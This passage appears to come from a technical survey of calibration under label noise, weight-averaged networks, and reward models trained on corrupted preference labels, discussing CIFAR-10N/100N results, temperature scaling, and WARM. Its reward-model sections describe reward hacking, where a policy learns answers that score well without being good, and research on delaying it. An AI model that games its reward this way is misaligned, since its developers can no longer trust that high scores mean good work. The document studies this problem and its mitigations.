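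At 40% noise the model was 78.2% accurate. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a shortfall in confidence of 27 points with three answer options and 30 with twelve. The measured shortfall is a little smaller, perhaps because the model already tended to be overconfident. However, each result with noisy labels comes from a single run, and the training software also fitted temperatures to noisy labels, which can lower confidence further.

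### ECE on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

Morales-Brotons and colleagues give ECE for their noisy-label networks only in an appendix. The table shows test results in per cent for networks trained on all the images. The EMA networks are those with the best validation accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Epochs | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, SGD | 111–118 | 78.09 | 20.79 | 30.22 |
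| CIFAR-10N, EMA | 109–124 | 86.40 | 21.66 | 32.93 |
| CIFAR-10N, EMA with recomputed statistics | 109–124 | 86.71 | 15.86 | 30.94 |
| CIFAR-100N, SGD | 200 | 55.47 | 24.76 | 17.10 |
| CIFAR-100N, EMA | 82–91 | 64.18 | 4.36 | 11.72 |
| CIFAR-100N, EMA with recomputed statistics | 82–91 | 65.15 | 3.24 | 9.80 |

ECE does not show the direction of miscalibration, and Morales-Brotons and colleagues do not state whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident. For the EMA on CIFAR-10N, however, overconfidence cannot account for all of the ECE. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a bin can be overconfident by at most its error rate, and all the overconfident bins together can contribute at most the network's overall error rate to ECE. The EMA with recomputed statistics had an error rate of 13.3% and an ECE of 15.9%, so underconfident bins must contribute at least 2.6 points. With the old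 statistics, they must contribute at least 8 points. Given the effect of noise on confidence, nearly all of the ECE is probably underconfidence, which would put the mean confidence of the EMA with recomputed statistics at about 71%.

The SGD network on CIFAR-10N was probably underconfident too, with a mean confidence of about 57%. The same argument cannot settle this, because the network's error rate of 21.9% is slightly above its ECE. But if it were overconfident throughout, its mean confidence would be about 99% even though it was wrong on more than a fifth of the images, and its cross-entropy would normally be far higher than the reported 0.82. The network also came from the middle of training, whereas the overconfidence one might expect from SGD comes from eventually memorising the wrong labels. Mid-training results seem to be common for baselines on this dataset, since *ε-Softmax* (2025)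 lists the standard figure of 77.69% as a best-epoch accuracy.

On that reading, averaging with recomputed statistics raised mean confidence by about 14 points and accuracy by about 9, which reduced the underconfidence. With the old statistics, confidence rose by only about as much as accuracy, and ECE hardly changed. A plausible reason is that weight averaging shrinks the network's activations. The old statistics come from individual checkpoints with larger activations, so the network divides by too large a standard deviation and its logits shrink. The two EMA versions also had different memory lengths, which may account for part of the difference.

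The closest comparison for a fully trained SGD network comes from the runs on 80% of the CIFAR-10N images. At epoch 200, SGD classified 66.2% of the held-out images correctly, with an ECE of 24.9%. Its cross-entropy was 2.03, not far below the 2.30 of uniform guessing, which suggests many confident mistakes. It was probably overconfident, with a mean confidence of about 91%. The EMA from the same runs had an ECE of 18.3% and a mean confidence of about 67%.

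ECE may therefore fall by less than seven points even when a network changes from severely overconfident to severely underconfident. If a hospital sends only low-confidence scans to a doctor, overconfidence leaves mistakes unreviewed, while underconfidence sends the doctor too many scans that the network classified correctly.

Training on wrong labels also reverses the effect of stopping an EMA earlier, which consistently lowered ECE on clean labels. On CIFAR-10N, the EMA with the lowest validation loss stopped earlier than the one with the best accuracy and had a higher ECE (17.6% compared with 15.9%). This would be expected if the network starts out underconfident and becomes more confident during training.

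On CIFAR-100N, the EMA had an ECE of 3.2%, compared with 24.8% for SGD. SGD had memorised all the wrong labels by epoch 200, so it was probably overconfident. The EMA's low ECE is harder to explain. The formula for q predicts a mean confidence of only 39% for a network that has memorised nothing and faced purely random flips, but the EMA's mean confidence must lie within 3.2 points of its 65.2% accuracy.

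One possible explanation is that underconfidence and overconfidence cancelled out. A network that starts out underconfident and becomes overconfident as it memorises must at some point have a mean confidence equal to its accuracy. The EMA may have stopped near that point by chance, since the stopping rule used only accuracy. Human labelling errors could also contribute. Workers rarely mislabel easy pictures, so a network can be confident about those without memorising anything. In either case, an ECE of 3% on this dataset is no reason to expect an EMA to be well calibrated on other noisy data.

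### Fitting a temperature to wrong labels

Temperature scaling raised the ECE of every CIFAR-10N network in the table to above 30%, probably because the researchers fitted the temperature to noisy labels. They do not state which labels they used. In the 80% runs, scaling raised the EMA's ECE on the held-out images from 18.3% to 30.2%. The researchers almost certainly used clean labels for scoring and, according to the paper, fitted the temperature on the same images. Fitting it to those clean labels would not have raised ECE by 12 points.

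The size of the error also fits this explanation. Fitting a temperature to noisy labels moves the network's confidence roughly to the rate at which its predictions match those labels, which is q for random flips. This predicts a confidence shortfall of 30.3 points for SGD on CIFAR-10N and 34.1 for the EMA with recomputed statistics, and the reported ECEs are 30.2% and 30.9%. The EMA's ECE may be lower than predicted because the network had learned some of the workers' habitual mistakes, so its predictions matched more of the noisy labels.

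For the SGD network at epoch 200, scaling lowered ECE only slightly, from 24.9% to 22.7%. But if the network was overconfident before scaling and underconfident afterwards, its mean confidence fell from about 91% to about 43%.

The prediction fails on CIFAR-100N. The predicted shortfall for the EMA with recomputed statistics is 25.9 points, but ECE after scaling was only 9.8%. For confidence to equal the agreement rate, the network's predictions would have to match about 55% of the noisy labels. The network would then have to reproduce many of the workers' mistakes or have memorised some of the labels used for the fit. The noisy-label explanation is therefore well supported for CIFAR-10N but only plausible for CIFAR-100N.

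Controlled experiments show the same damage. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, trained networks on medical images with clean labels, then flipped 20% of the held-out labels before fitting the temperature. The table gives a ResNet-50's percentage ECE on clean test labels, calculated using bins with equal numbers of images.

| Images | No scaling | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Noisy labels with correction |
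|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.59 | 1.63 | 11.81 | 1.52 |
| Skin lesions | 3.51 | 1.98 | 18.75 | 3.04 |
| Colon tissue | 11.50 | 2.23 | 13.00 | 2.42 |

In all three cases, fitting the temperature to noisy labels was worse than not scaling at all. The fitted temperature rose roughly linearly with the noise rate, because the wrong labels made the networks look less accurate and therefore overconfident.

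### Calibrating with a few clean labels

The simplest remedy is to have experts check a small random sample of held-out labels. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs few labels. With 500 clean labels, the standard error of an accuracy near 87% is 1.5 points, which is small compared with the EMA's shortfall of about 16 points. The sample should not consist only of images on which the annotators agree, because those are easier than average and would overstate the network's accuracy.

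Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1. In the ten-class example, where the true class has a probability of 0.60 and the others share the rest equally, T = 0.5 raises the confidence to 0.95. Changing the temperature would leave the EMA's accuracy gain intact. The conflict between the two benefits is therefore partly a problem of overall confidence, which a temperature fitted on clean labels could correct. Morales-Brotons and colleagues do not compare the EMA with SGD after this correction. Their cross-entropy results on CIFAR-10N are encouraging, since the EMA scored 0.56 even without a suitable temperature, compared with 0.82 for SGD.

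### Correcting the accuracy for a known noise rate

Without clean labels, one can estimate how accurate the network would have been on them. Wrong labels do not affect a network's confidence on held-out images, only its measured accuracy in each bin. If Ã is the share of noisy labels in a bin that match the predictions, Penso solves the formula for q to get the clean accuracy:

A = (Ã − η/(K−1)) / (1 − η − η/(K−1))

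For example, with ten classes and 40% label noise, a bin might have a mean confidence of 0.80 while half its predictions match the noisy labels. The network looks overconfident by 30 percentage points. But the corrected accuracy is (0.50 − 0.044)/(0.60 − 0.044) = 0.82, so the network is underconfident by 2 points. Penso then chooses the temperature that minimises the ECE calculated from the corrected accuracies. In the medical experiments, this worked nearly as well as using clean labels.

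The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 500 noisy labels and the EMA's accuracy, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is 4.0 points, so matching the precision of clean labels would take about seven times as many noisy ones. The result also depends on the assumed noise rate. In the example, assuming 30% noise would give a corrected accuracy of 0.70 instead of 0.82. Penso found that when the true rate was 20%, a fairly wide range of assumed rates still worked much better than no correction.

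A single noise rate is not enough when some label confusions are more common than others. Penso's general version uses a matrix P of the probabilities that each true class receives each label. The clean accuracy in each bin is the sum of the diagonal entries of M̃·P⁻¹, where M̃ is the bin's table of predicted classes against noisy labels.

In practice, P is usually unknown. Penso also trained networks on noisy labels and estimated P during training. With 20% noise, the estimated correction gave an ECE of 2.6% on colon tissue, compared with 12.3% for ordinary noisy scaling. On skin lesions it gave 6.5%, which was better than the 19.1% for ordinary noisy scaling but worse than the 4.8% without scaling. On chest X-rays with 5% noise, it gave 12.8%, which was worse than the 5.9% for ordinary noisy scaling. More than 60% of these X-rays belonged to one class, which made P hard to estimate.

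The training method behind these estimates can also prevent underconfidence. During training, an added layer multiplies the network's probabilities by the estimated noise matrix, and the loss compares the result with the noisy labels. The layer is removed after training. With 40% random flips, it turns a probability of 1 into 0.6, so the network can be fully confident in the true class and still fit the noisy labels. One could average this network's weights, but its confidence would depend on how accurately the layer had estimated the noise.

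Human errors are harder to correct for because they vary from picture to picture. After scaling, the EMA's confidence on CIFAR-10N was about 56%. If that was its true rate of agreement with the noisy labels, the simple formula would estimate its clean accuracy at 92%, when it was actually 86.7%. The correction would make the network overconfident by about six points, which is still much better than leaving it underconfident by 31.

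### Several annotators, or an unknown noise rate

If several people label each example, their agreements and disagreements can reveal their error rates. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use this for yes-or-no problems. Let a be the probability that an annotator wrongly answers yes, and b the probability that the annotator correctly does so. They replace the answer A (1 for yes, 0 for no) with

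U = (A − a)/(b − a)

Suppose an annotator says yes to 10% of the items whose true answer is no (a = 0.1) and 80% of the items whose true answer is yes (b = 0.8). A yes then counts as 1.29 and a no as −0.14. These values average to 1 when the true answer is yes and to 0 when it is no. Three annotators are enough to estimate the rates if they do better than chance and their mistakes are independent given the true answer.

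On four tabular datasets with simulated annotators, fitting a temperature to the uncorrected labels always raised ECE, from 6.4% to 15.3% in one case. Fitting it to corrected labels lowered ECE on three datasets but raised it from 10.7% to 12.1% on the fourth. A more flexible correction, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with the average corrected label, brought ECE below 2.5% on all four.

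Hanada and Futami also tested this bin method on CIFAR-10N, using CLIP to distinguish animals from vehicles. Without the noise correction, ECE against the workers' averaged answers fell from 2.8% to 0.5%, but ECE against the official labels rose. With the correction, ECE against the official labels fell, so anyone who checked calibration only against the workers' answers would have chosen the uncorrected version, which was worse.

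*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) needs neither a noise rate nor repeated labels. It gives less weight to held-out labels that contradict the model's predictions. For random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, it lowered ECE from 15.8% to 5.3% at 10% noise and from 21.2% to 12.7% at 30%. But at 40%, the approximate noise rate of CIFAR-100N and the worst CIFAR-10N labels, it raised ECE from 18.5% to 19.8%. The method also relies on the model's predictions to identify wrong labels, which is risky if the model has learned the annotators' habitual mistakes.

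None of these calibration studies tested weight-averaged networks. The corrections use only predictions and labels, so they should apply to an EMA or a soup as they do to any other network. It is still unknown whether averaging improves calibration once both the averaged and unaveraged networks have a properly corrected temperature.

### When annotators disagree for good reason

Some disagreement between labelers reflects real ambiguity, in which case even an expert's single label can be misleading. If 70% of people see a cat in a blurry picture and 30% see a dog, a majority vote records only "cat". A network trained on such votes can look well calibrated when tested against them, yet be too confident about what people would answer.

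CIFAR-10H can be used to test this because it has about 51 human answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measured ECE against the spread of those answers. Temperature scaling on majority votes left an ECE of 4.3% for a ResNet-50 and 4.5% for a vision transformer, while methods that allowed for ambiguity brought it below 2%. Dogah's *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that fitting to single labels did worse than fitting to the full spread of answers in all nine cases tested, with Brier scores differing by 0.002 to 0.134.

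The lower confidence of a network trained on varied human answers may therefore be partly justified. On CIFAR-10N, probably only a small part of the EMA's shortfall in confidence is justified in this way, because the "worst" labels make people seem to disagree more than they do.

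## Reward models trained on corrupted preference labels

Few researchers have tested soups on mislabelled images, but there is a more direct test with language models, where the labels record which of two answers someone preferred. Developers use such labels to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. If two answers score r_1 and r_2, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

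P = 1 / (1 + exp(r_2 − r_1))

Training minimises cross-entropy on the labels, so the difference between the two answers' scores, known as the reward margin, works like a logit. Reinforcement learning then trains another language model, the policy, to give answers that the reward model scores more highly. If this training goes on too long, the policy tends to find answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking.

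Preference labels are noisy because annotators often disagree. *WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% for the annotators of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model. If every pair had one right answer and annotators erred independently, each would be wrong about 16% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that 50 new annotators agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

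Estimates of the noise rate vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that software for detecting suspicious labels flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, 48% in a dataset of Reddit answers and 6% in UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model. Such software compares labels with a model's predictions, so a rate near 50% may only mean that the model could not predict the preferences.

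### How WARM makes and averages its models

Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaged reward models (WARM) on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each pair, in place of human annotators. The reward models were copies of a much smaller model, PaLM-XXS, which had already been trained to write summaries.

The researchers made the copies differ in three ways:

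- Each run saw the training pairs in a different order.
- The learning rate was 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001, and the share of units switched off at random during training was 5% or 10%.
- Runs started from different checkpoints of the summary-writing model, taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. The paper calls this Baklava.

To keep the models connected, the researchers started every run with the same final layer, which they had fitted in advance. They trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs, and took the plain mean of the best M models' parameters. They also report accuracy on these pairs, which slightly favours the selected models.

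Averaging checkpoints from a single run, the approach that worked on CIFAR-N, helped less because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar. But that comparison used uncorrupted labels, so it does not show whether an EMA would help with noisy preferences.

### Swapping a quarter of the labels

To test robustness to label noise, Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in a random 25% of the training pairs. They compared the weight average of two models with an ensemble that averages the models' scores. The table gives approximate accuracies from their main example, in which both runs used the same settings. On swapped pairs, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better.

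| Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training, swapped labels | 45–49 | Lower |
| Training, correct labels | 89–90 | Slightly lower |
| Validation, same kind of summaries | 77–78 | Equal or slightly higher |
| Out-of-distribution, summaries by other models | 71–72 | Higher |

The weight average had memorised fewer of the swapped labels and did better on new preference pairs, and the same pattern appeared with other pairs of models. But the effects are small. A model that is right on 77% of new preference pairs would agree with about 23% of swapped labels without memorising any of them. The average still agreed with around 45%, so it had kept most of the memorised errors.

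In this example, all the results on out-of-distribution pairs are within about one percentage point of each other, although the paper describes the average as "far better" than the ensemble on such pairs. Comparable models trained on unswapped labels scored about 76% on these pairs. Swapping labels therefore lowered the score by about five points, and averaging two models recovered at most one of them.

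### The argument about shared features

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference between the weight average and the ensemble with a simplified two-layer model, in which each run either learns or misses each of the features z_1 to z_F.

1. Let f_j be 1 if a run learns feature j and 0 if it does not. The probability of learning it is p_j.
2. The final layer gives weight z_j to every feature that the run has learned and ignores the rest. The feature's contribution to the score is therefore f_j × f_j, which equals f_j, times its strength in the input.
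3. An ensemble averages these contributions over the runs. With many runs, feature j counts for p_j.
4. Weight averaging averages each layer separately. The mean of the first layer contains feature j with strength p_j, and so does the mean of the final layer. The averaged network multiplies the two, so the feature counts for p_j².

A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength in both the ensemble and the weight average. A feature that a tenth of the runs learn is scaled by 0.1 in the ensemble and by 0.01 in the weight average. With L layers and similar assumptions at each, the weight average would scale feature j by p_j^L, where p_j is the fraction of runs that learn it.

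With two runs, a feature learned by just one of them contributes half its value to the ensemble's margin and a quarter to the weight average's. Suppose both runs learn a feature that favours the better summary by 1, and one run also memorises a swapped label through a feature that favours the worse summary by 3. The ensemble's margin is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it scores the worse summary higher. The weight average's margin is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so it scores the better one higher.

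The derivation assumes that the features are orthogonal (they do not overlap), that the input is a list of slightly noisy copies of them, and that each feature sits in the same place in every run. The last assumption is plausible when the runs share a pre-trained model. The derivation of the final layer also assumes unlimited training data, which fits poorly with an argument about memorisation because a model with unlimited data has no particular examples to memorise. The derivation includes no wrong labels. The researchers connect it to label noise afterwards by supposing that models fit wrong labels through features that few runs share.

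That supposition is reasonable, and the lower agreement with swapped labels supports it. But all the runs train on the same swapped pairs. If they memorise a pair through the same feature, p_j is close to 1 and averaging does not remove the error, which may be why so much memorisation remained.

The squared probability also depends on both layers changing substantially during training. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, the linear approximation holds and the averaged model behaves like the ensemble. The formula applies equally to good and bad features, so averaging would also weaken a useful feature that only a few runs learn.

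### Policies trained against the average

Ramé and colleagues then trained policies to write summaries that score well. They monitored reward hacking with a larger reward model kept out of training, and used PaLM-L to compare summaries from different policies.

The policy trained against an average of six reward models beat the original summary-writing model in 99.8% of comparisons and a policy trained against the best single reward model in 79.4%. Averaging all ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the last four were less accurate.

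These results all come from unswapped labels. With 25% of the labels swapped, the weight averages again did better than single models and a two-model ensemble when scored by the larger reward model. The researchers do not report PaLM-L evaluations of those policies. They never tested a six-model ensemble because of the cost, so the six-model average's advantage over an ensemble is partly due to its larger number of models.

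Their best-of-N tests, in which a fixed model writes N summaries and the reward model picks one, give clearer evidence about label noise. With 1,000 summaries per post, the six-model average's picks beat those of the best single model by up to roughly 0.35 points of the larger model's reward with correct labels, and by almost 0.6 with swapped labels. The gain was also larger with swapped labels when N was only eight. Averaging therefore seems to help more when labels are noisy, even though the difference hardly appears in accuracy.

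PaLM-L both supplied the training labels and judged the summaries, which limits what we can conclude from the win rates. If it was biased toward long summaries, a policy that exploited this bias would win more comparisons.

### A bias that every run learns

The paper acknowledges that weight averaging does not remove biases in the preference data. If every reward model relies on summary length, the weight-averaged model probably will too. The paper also notes that an ensemble can combine models with different architectures, and that disagreement among its members can serve as a warning, while a weight-averaged model gives only one score.

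The feature argument also implies that weight averaging could make a shared bias more influential. Suppose all runs learn to reward length, but only 80% learn to check whether a summary is faithful to the post, and the two features are equally strong. Faithfulness then counts for 0.8 times as much as length in an ensemble, but only 0.64 times as much in a weight average. This follows from the same formula as the claimed protection, though nobody appears to have measured it.

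Random label errors can also produce a shared bias. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with different fractions of the labels swapped. For the 86-million-weight DeBERTa, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. This is plausibly because length is easy to learn even when noise hides subtler qualities. If every run learns this bias, it is a shared error, which averaging cannot remove.

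Human mistakes are even less random. Wu asked people to choose an answer, then showed them the other one as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain their choice. People failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials. Language models used as judges accepted such a switch more often when their original preference was weak, which suggests that errors concentrate on close comparisons.

Label errors do the most harm when they fall on pairs with small reward margins. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the trained model disagreed with an uncorrupted one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps affected the clearest pairs. Ramé and colleagues swapped labels without regard to content, so they did not test errors concentrated in the close pairs.

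Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging reward models trained on labels from different groups of annotators. This could help because the models would not all share the biases peculiar to one group, although any bias common to all the groups would remain. They found that averaging a model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness gave a model that captured both.

### How much flipped labels hurt a single model

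Weight averaging can only repair damage that label noise has done, and random flips often do little damage to accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained four language models as reward models on each of four preference datasets, with 30% of the labels flipped. Fourteen of the 16 reward models kept at least 88% of their accuracy. The other two, both based on Llama2-7B, kept 79% on HH-RLHF and 85% on a safety dataset.

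These percentages overstate how well the models do, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses 35% of its advantage over guessing.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness for a model with eight billion weights. The model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, when a quarter of the training labels were replaced with random ones, and 75.7% when half were replaced. Random replacement is milder than flipping because a random label is sometimes right.

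Wu argues that accuracy understates the damage. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But its average reward margin halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and Gemma-2-2B's halved at 33%.

Margins can shrink without the reward model ranking answers any worse, though. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer, so the ideal margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If 16% of labels are flipped, only 77% of the labels favour that answer, and the ideal margin for the noisy labels is 1.2. A model that learned these labels perfectly would lose almost half its margin while still ranking every pair correctly. Random flips reduce the confidence of image classifiers in the same way. If all margins shrink by the same factor, best-of-N selection does not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

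Changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the model's ranking reversed on 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, as judged by the noisy test labels. Such nearly balanced changes look like random variation between models, which averaging can reduce.

In a best-of-64 test, the benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Wu also found that the highest score from the corrupted models kept rising with the number of candidates, which is unsurprising because the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of eight even if the scores are random.

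How much WARM helps also depends on the length of training. Ramé and colleagues trained each model on 1.28 million examples drawn from about 120,000 posts, which would be around ten passes over the data if each post supplied one pair. Wu made a single pass. A model that sees each wrong label once has little chance to memorise it, so WARM's protection against memorisation should matter less in Wu's setup.

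Specialised methods for noisy labels can also improve on standard training. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and compared 16 such methods, including their own. Their method lowered the mean squared error of the predicted rewards from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.120 to 0.107 on another. They did not test weight averaging. Their reward models were small networks on top of a frozen language model, so a soup would need the small networks to share a starting point too.

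### Later tests of WARM

Later comparisons give clearer evidence that weight averaging beats a single reward model than that it beats an ensemble. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a policy. They compared policies trained with the latest reward model, the weight average of all the reward models so far, and an ensemble of them.

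The three options performed similarly and differed significantly only when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Training one reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked better than any of the three.

This experiment replicates WARM only loosely. The reward models had just 70 or 160 million weights, and each trained on answers from a different policy. Their final layers started from random weights, whereas WARM fits the final layer in advance to keep the models connected.

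*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses WARM as a baseline for EPPO, its own method against reward hacking, on the larger Llama3-8B. GPT-4 compared EPPO's answers with those of each baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons EPPO won, counting each tie as half a win, so a lower number means a stronger baseline. The KL penalty in the second row discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

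| Rival | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 84.5 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Single reward model, KL penalty | 74.0 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 77.5 | 77.5 | 70.5 | 66.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 66.5 | 75.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 74.5 | 76.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| WARM | 72.5 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 |

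WARM did better than the single reward model and the mean-score ensemble on all four tests. It did better than each of the other three alternatives on two tests and worse on two. A single model with a KL penalty was therefore about as good as WARM and used a fraction of the training compute. These comparisons are indirect, because no test compared WARM's answers directly with those of these five methods.

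*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tests a different kind of average, between a reward model for generated images and the model it started from. No mixture predicted preferences better than the reward model alone. This does not contradict WARM, because the starting model had not learned the preferences.

None of these later studies repeated the experiment with swapped labels. The evidence that averaging makes reward models more robust to label noise therefore comes mainly from the original paper, which used one summarisation task and one family of models.

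### Calibration of reward models

Calibration measurements for averaged reward models are even harder to find. Ramé and colleagues note that reward models can be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar answers, but they report accuracy, rewards and win rates, not ECE.

Shen and colleagues calculated ECE for single models by presenting each test pair in both orders and comparing the predicted probability that the first answer was better with how often it was. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback had an ECE of 18.3%, which fell to 8.6% when 30% of the training labels were flipped. The flips pushed the probabilities towards 0.5, which presumably offset the original overconfidence, but the lower ECE does not make the noisier model more useful.

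*InfAlign* (2024) defines calibration differently, as a match between an answer's reward and its rank among other answers to the same prompt. A single reward model trained on helpfulness preferences was miscalibrated by this definition on most of the ten prompts examined.

If the feature argument is right, a weight average should have smaller margins than an ensemble of the same models, and so be less confident. That would improve calibration only if the individual models were overconfident, as the model trained on unflipped UltraFeedback labels seems to have been.

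The size of the margins also affects policy training. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, so a weight average with smaller margins could delay reward hacking merely by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. Ramé and colleagues partly rule this out, because their averaged models also gave better results when the policies had moved equally far. A direct test would rescale the single and averaged reward models to the same typical margin before training the policies.

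## Large comparisons that show when averaged models break down

Most experiments on calibration and label noise average a few models that were likely to combine well. Studies that try hundreds or thousands of combinations also record the failures, so they are a better guide to when averaging works. Nearly all of these larger studies measure only accuracy or loss, so they don't show how averaging affects calibration or label memorisation.

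### How much training the models should share

Ghyselincks, Mackenzie and Shelhamer (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *When is Model Souping Tasty?* They trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and saved a checkpoint every ten epochs. From each of 26 branch points, they trained four copies to convergence with different optimiser settings, which gave 104 models. They then averaged every pair equally, making 5,356 soups.

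Two models share their training up to the earlier of their branch points. Only 156 pairs branched from the same checkpoint, while the other 5,200 branched from different ones. Pairs that shared more epochs were more likely to make a successful soup, but pairs that shared too many gained little because the models were nearly identical. The largest gains came from pairs that shared an intermediate number of epochs.

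All 104 models descend from one training run on one dataset, and each model appears in 103 soups, so the 5,356 soups provide much less evidence than 5,356 independent tests would. The trend is probably general, but the best number of shared epochs will depend on the network and the task.

*PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) shows the same trade-off with ten VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100. PAPA repeatedly pulls the networks towards their common average during training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

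| Training | Ensemble | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 82.03 | 0.97 | 77.72 |
| PAPA | 79.88 | 79.65 | 79.08 |

When the networks were trained separately, the uniform soup did no better than guessing, which would give 1% accuracy. Pulling their weights closer together made the average usable but lowered the ensemble's accuracy by about two percentage points, presumably because the networks had become less diverse.

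### Predicting which pairs will mix

It would be useful to know in advance which models will mix. Ghyselincks and colleagues found that standard similarity measures predict this fairly well. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities p and q that two models give to the classes:

KL(p, q) = Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

The divergence between two models is zero if their predictions agree exactly. With two classes, it is 0.23 if the models give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and 1.76 if they give it 0.9 and 0.1. Pairs with a high divergence made poor soups, and pairs with a very low one had little to gain from averaging. Calculating the divergence for all the pairs requires running only the 104 models, not the 5,356 soups.

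KL divergence also depends on confidence. The models in the 0.9 and 0.6 example choose the same class, yet their divergence is well above zero. A model trained with label smoothing could therefore have a high divergence from an unsmoothed one mainly because it is less confident. Fitting a temperature to each model first would remove much of the difference in confidence.

Comparing weights directly is less reliable. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* (2024) reports that the weights of a set of fine-tuned models had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. That similarity mostly reflects the models' shared pre-training, and it fell to 0.19 when the models' mean was subtracted.

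The relationship between weight similarity and barriers also varies with architecture. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different parts of a dataset. Some simple fully connected networks had almost perpendicular weights but no barrier between them, while deep ResNet and VGG networks had barriers despite very similar weights. A similarity threshold that works for one architecture may therefore fail for another.

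*How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* (Zhang, Theus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount of noise in the optimiser's steps helps predict whether independently trained models can be merged. For language models, *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) chooses which models to merge, in what order and by which method, using similarity measures that require little computation.

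In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) also found that language models merge better when the base model already has good knowledge of their fine-tuning examples. Models fine-tuned on noisy labels could therefore merge less well, because a good base model's predictions will usually differ from the wrong labels. But they studied combining models with different skills, so the connection to label noise is only a guess.

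### What moderate transitivity means

Ghyselincks and colleagues call souping "moderately transitive". They found that if model A makes a good soup with B and another with C, then B and C usually make a good soup together, but not always. B and C had a high chance of mixing well only if A mixed well with both.

They see this as support for the idea that soups work when the models lie in the same low-loss region. If such a region were convex, the straight line between any two models in it would stay inside it. An L-shaped region is not convex. If model A sits at the corner and models B and C at the two ends, the lines from A to B and from A to C stay inside the region, but the line from B to C passes through an area of high loss.

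Distance can also break transitivity. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives an approximation for two networks that branched from a common point and then finished training:

excess loss at λ ≈ (λ(1−λ)/2) · dᵀ(λH_A + (1−λ)H_B)d

Here d is the difference between the two networks' weights, and H_A and H_B describe the curvature of the loss at each network. If B and C are equally far from A in opposite directions, they are twice as far from each other as from A. For the same curvature, the excess loss halfway between B and C is four times as large as it is halfway between A and either one.

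Ghyselincks and colleagues count a pair of models as compatible only if averaging them improves accuracy. B and C can therefore also count as incompatible because they are too similar, so a failed triple does not prove that there is a barrier.

Good results from averaging pairs of models are evidence that a soup of many models will work, but they don't guarantee it. The greedy method avoids this problem by testing the actual average each time it adds a model.

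### High learning rates in fine-tuning

Models that share all of their pre-training can still end up too far apart to average well. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model at a learning rate of 0.00003 and mixed its weights with those of models fine-tuned at other rates. When the second model's rate was ten times lower, some mixtures were more accurate than either model, but when it was ten times higher, the error rose along the line between the two models' weights.

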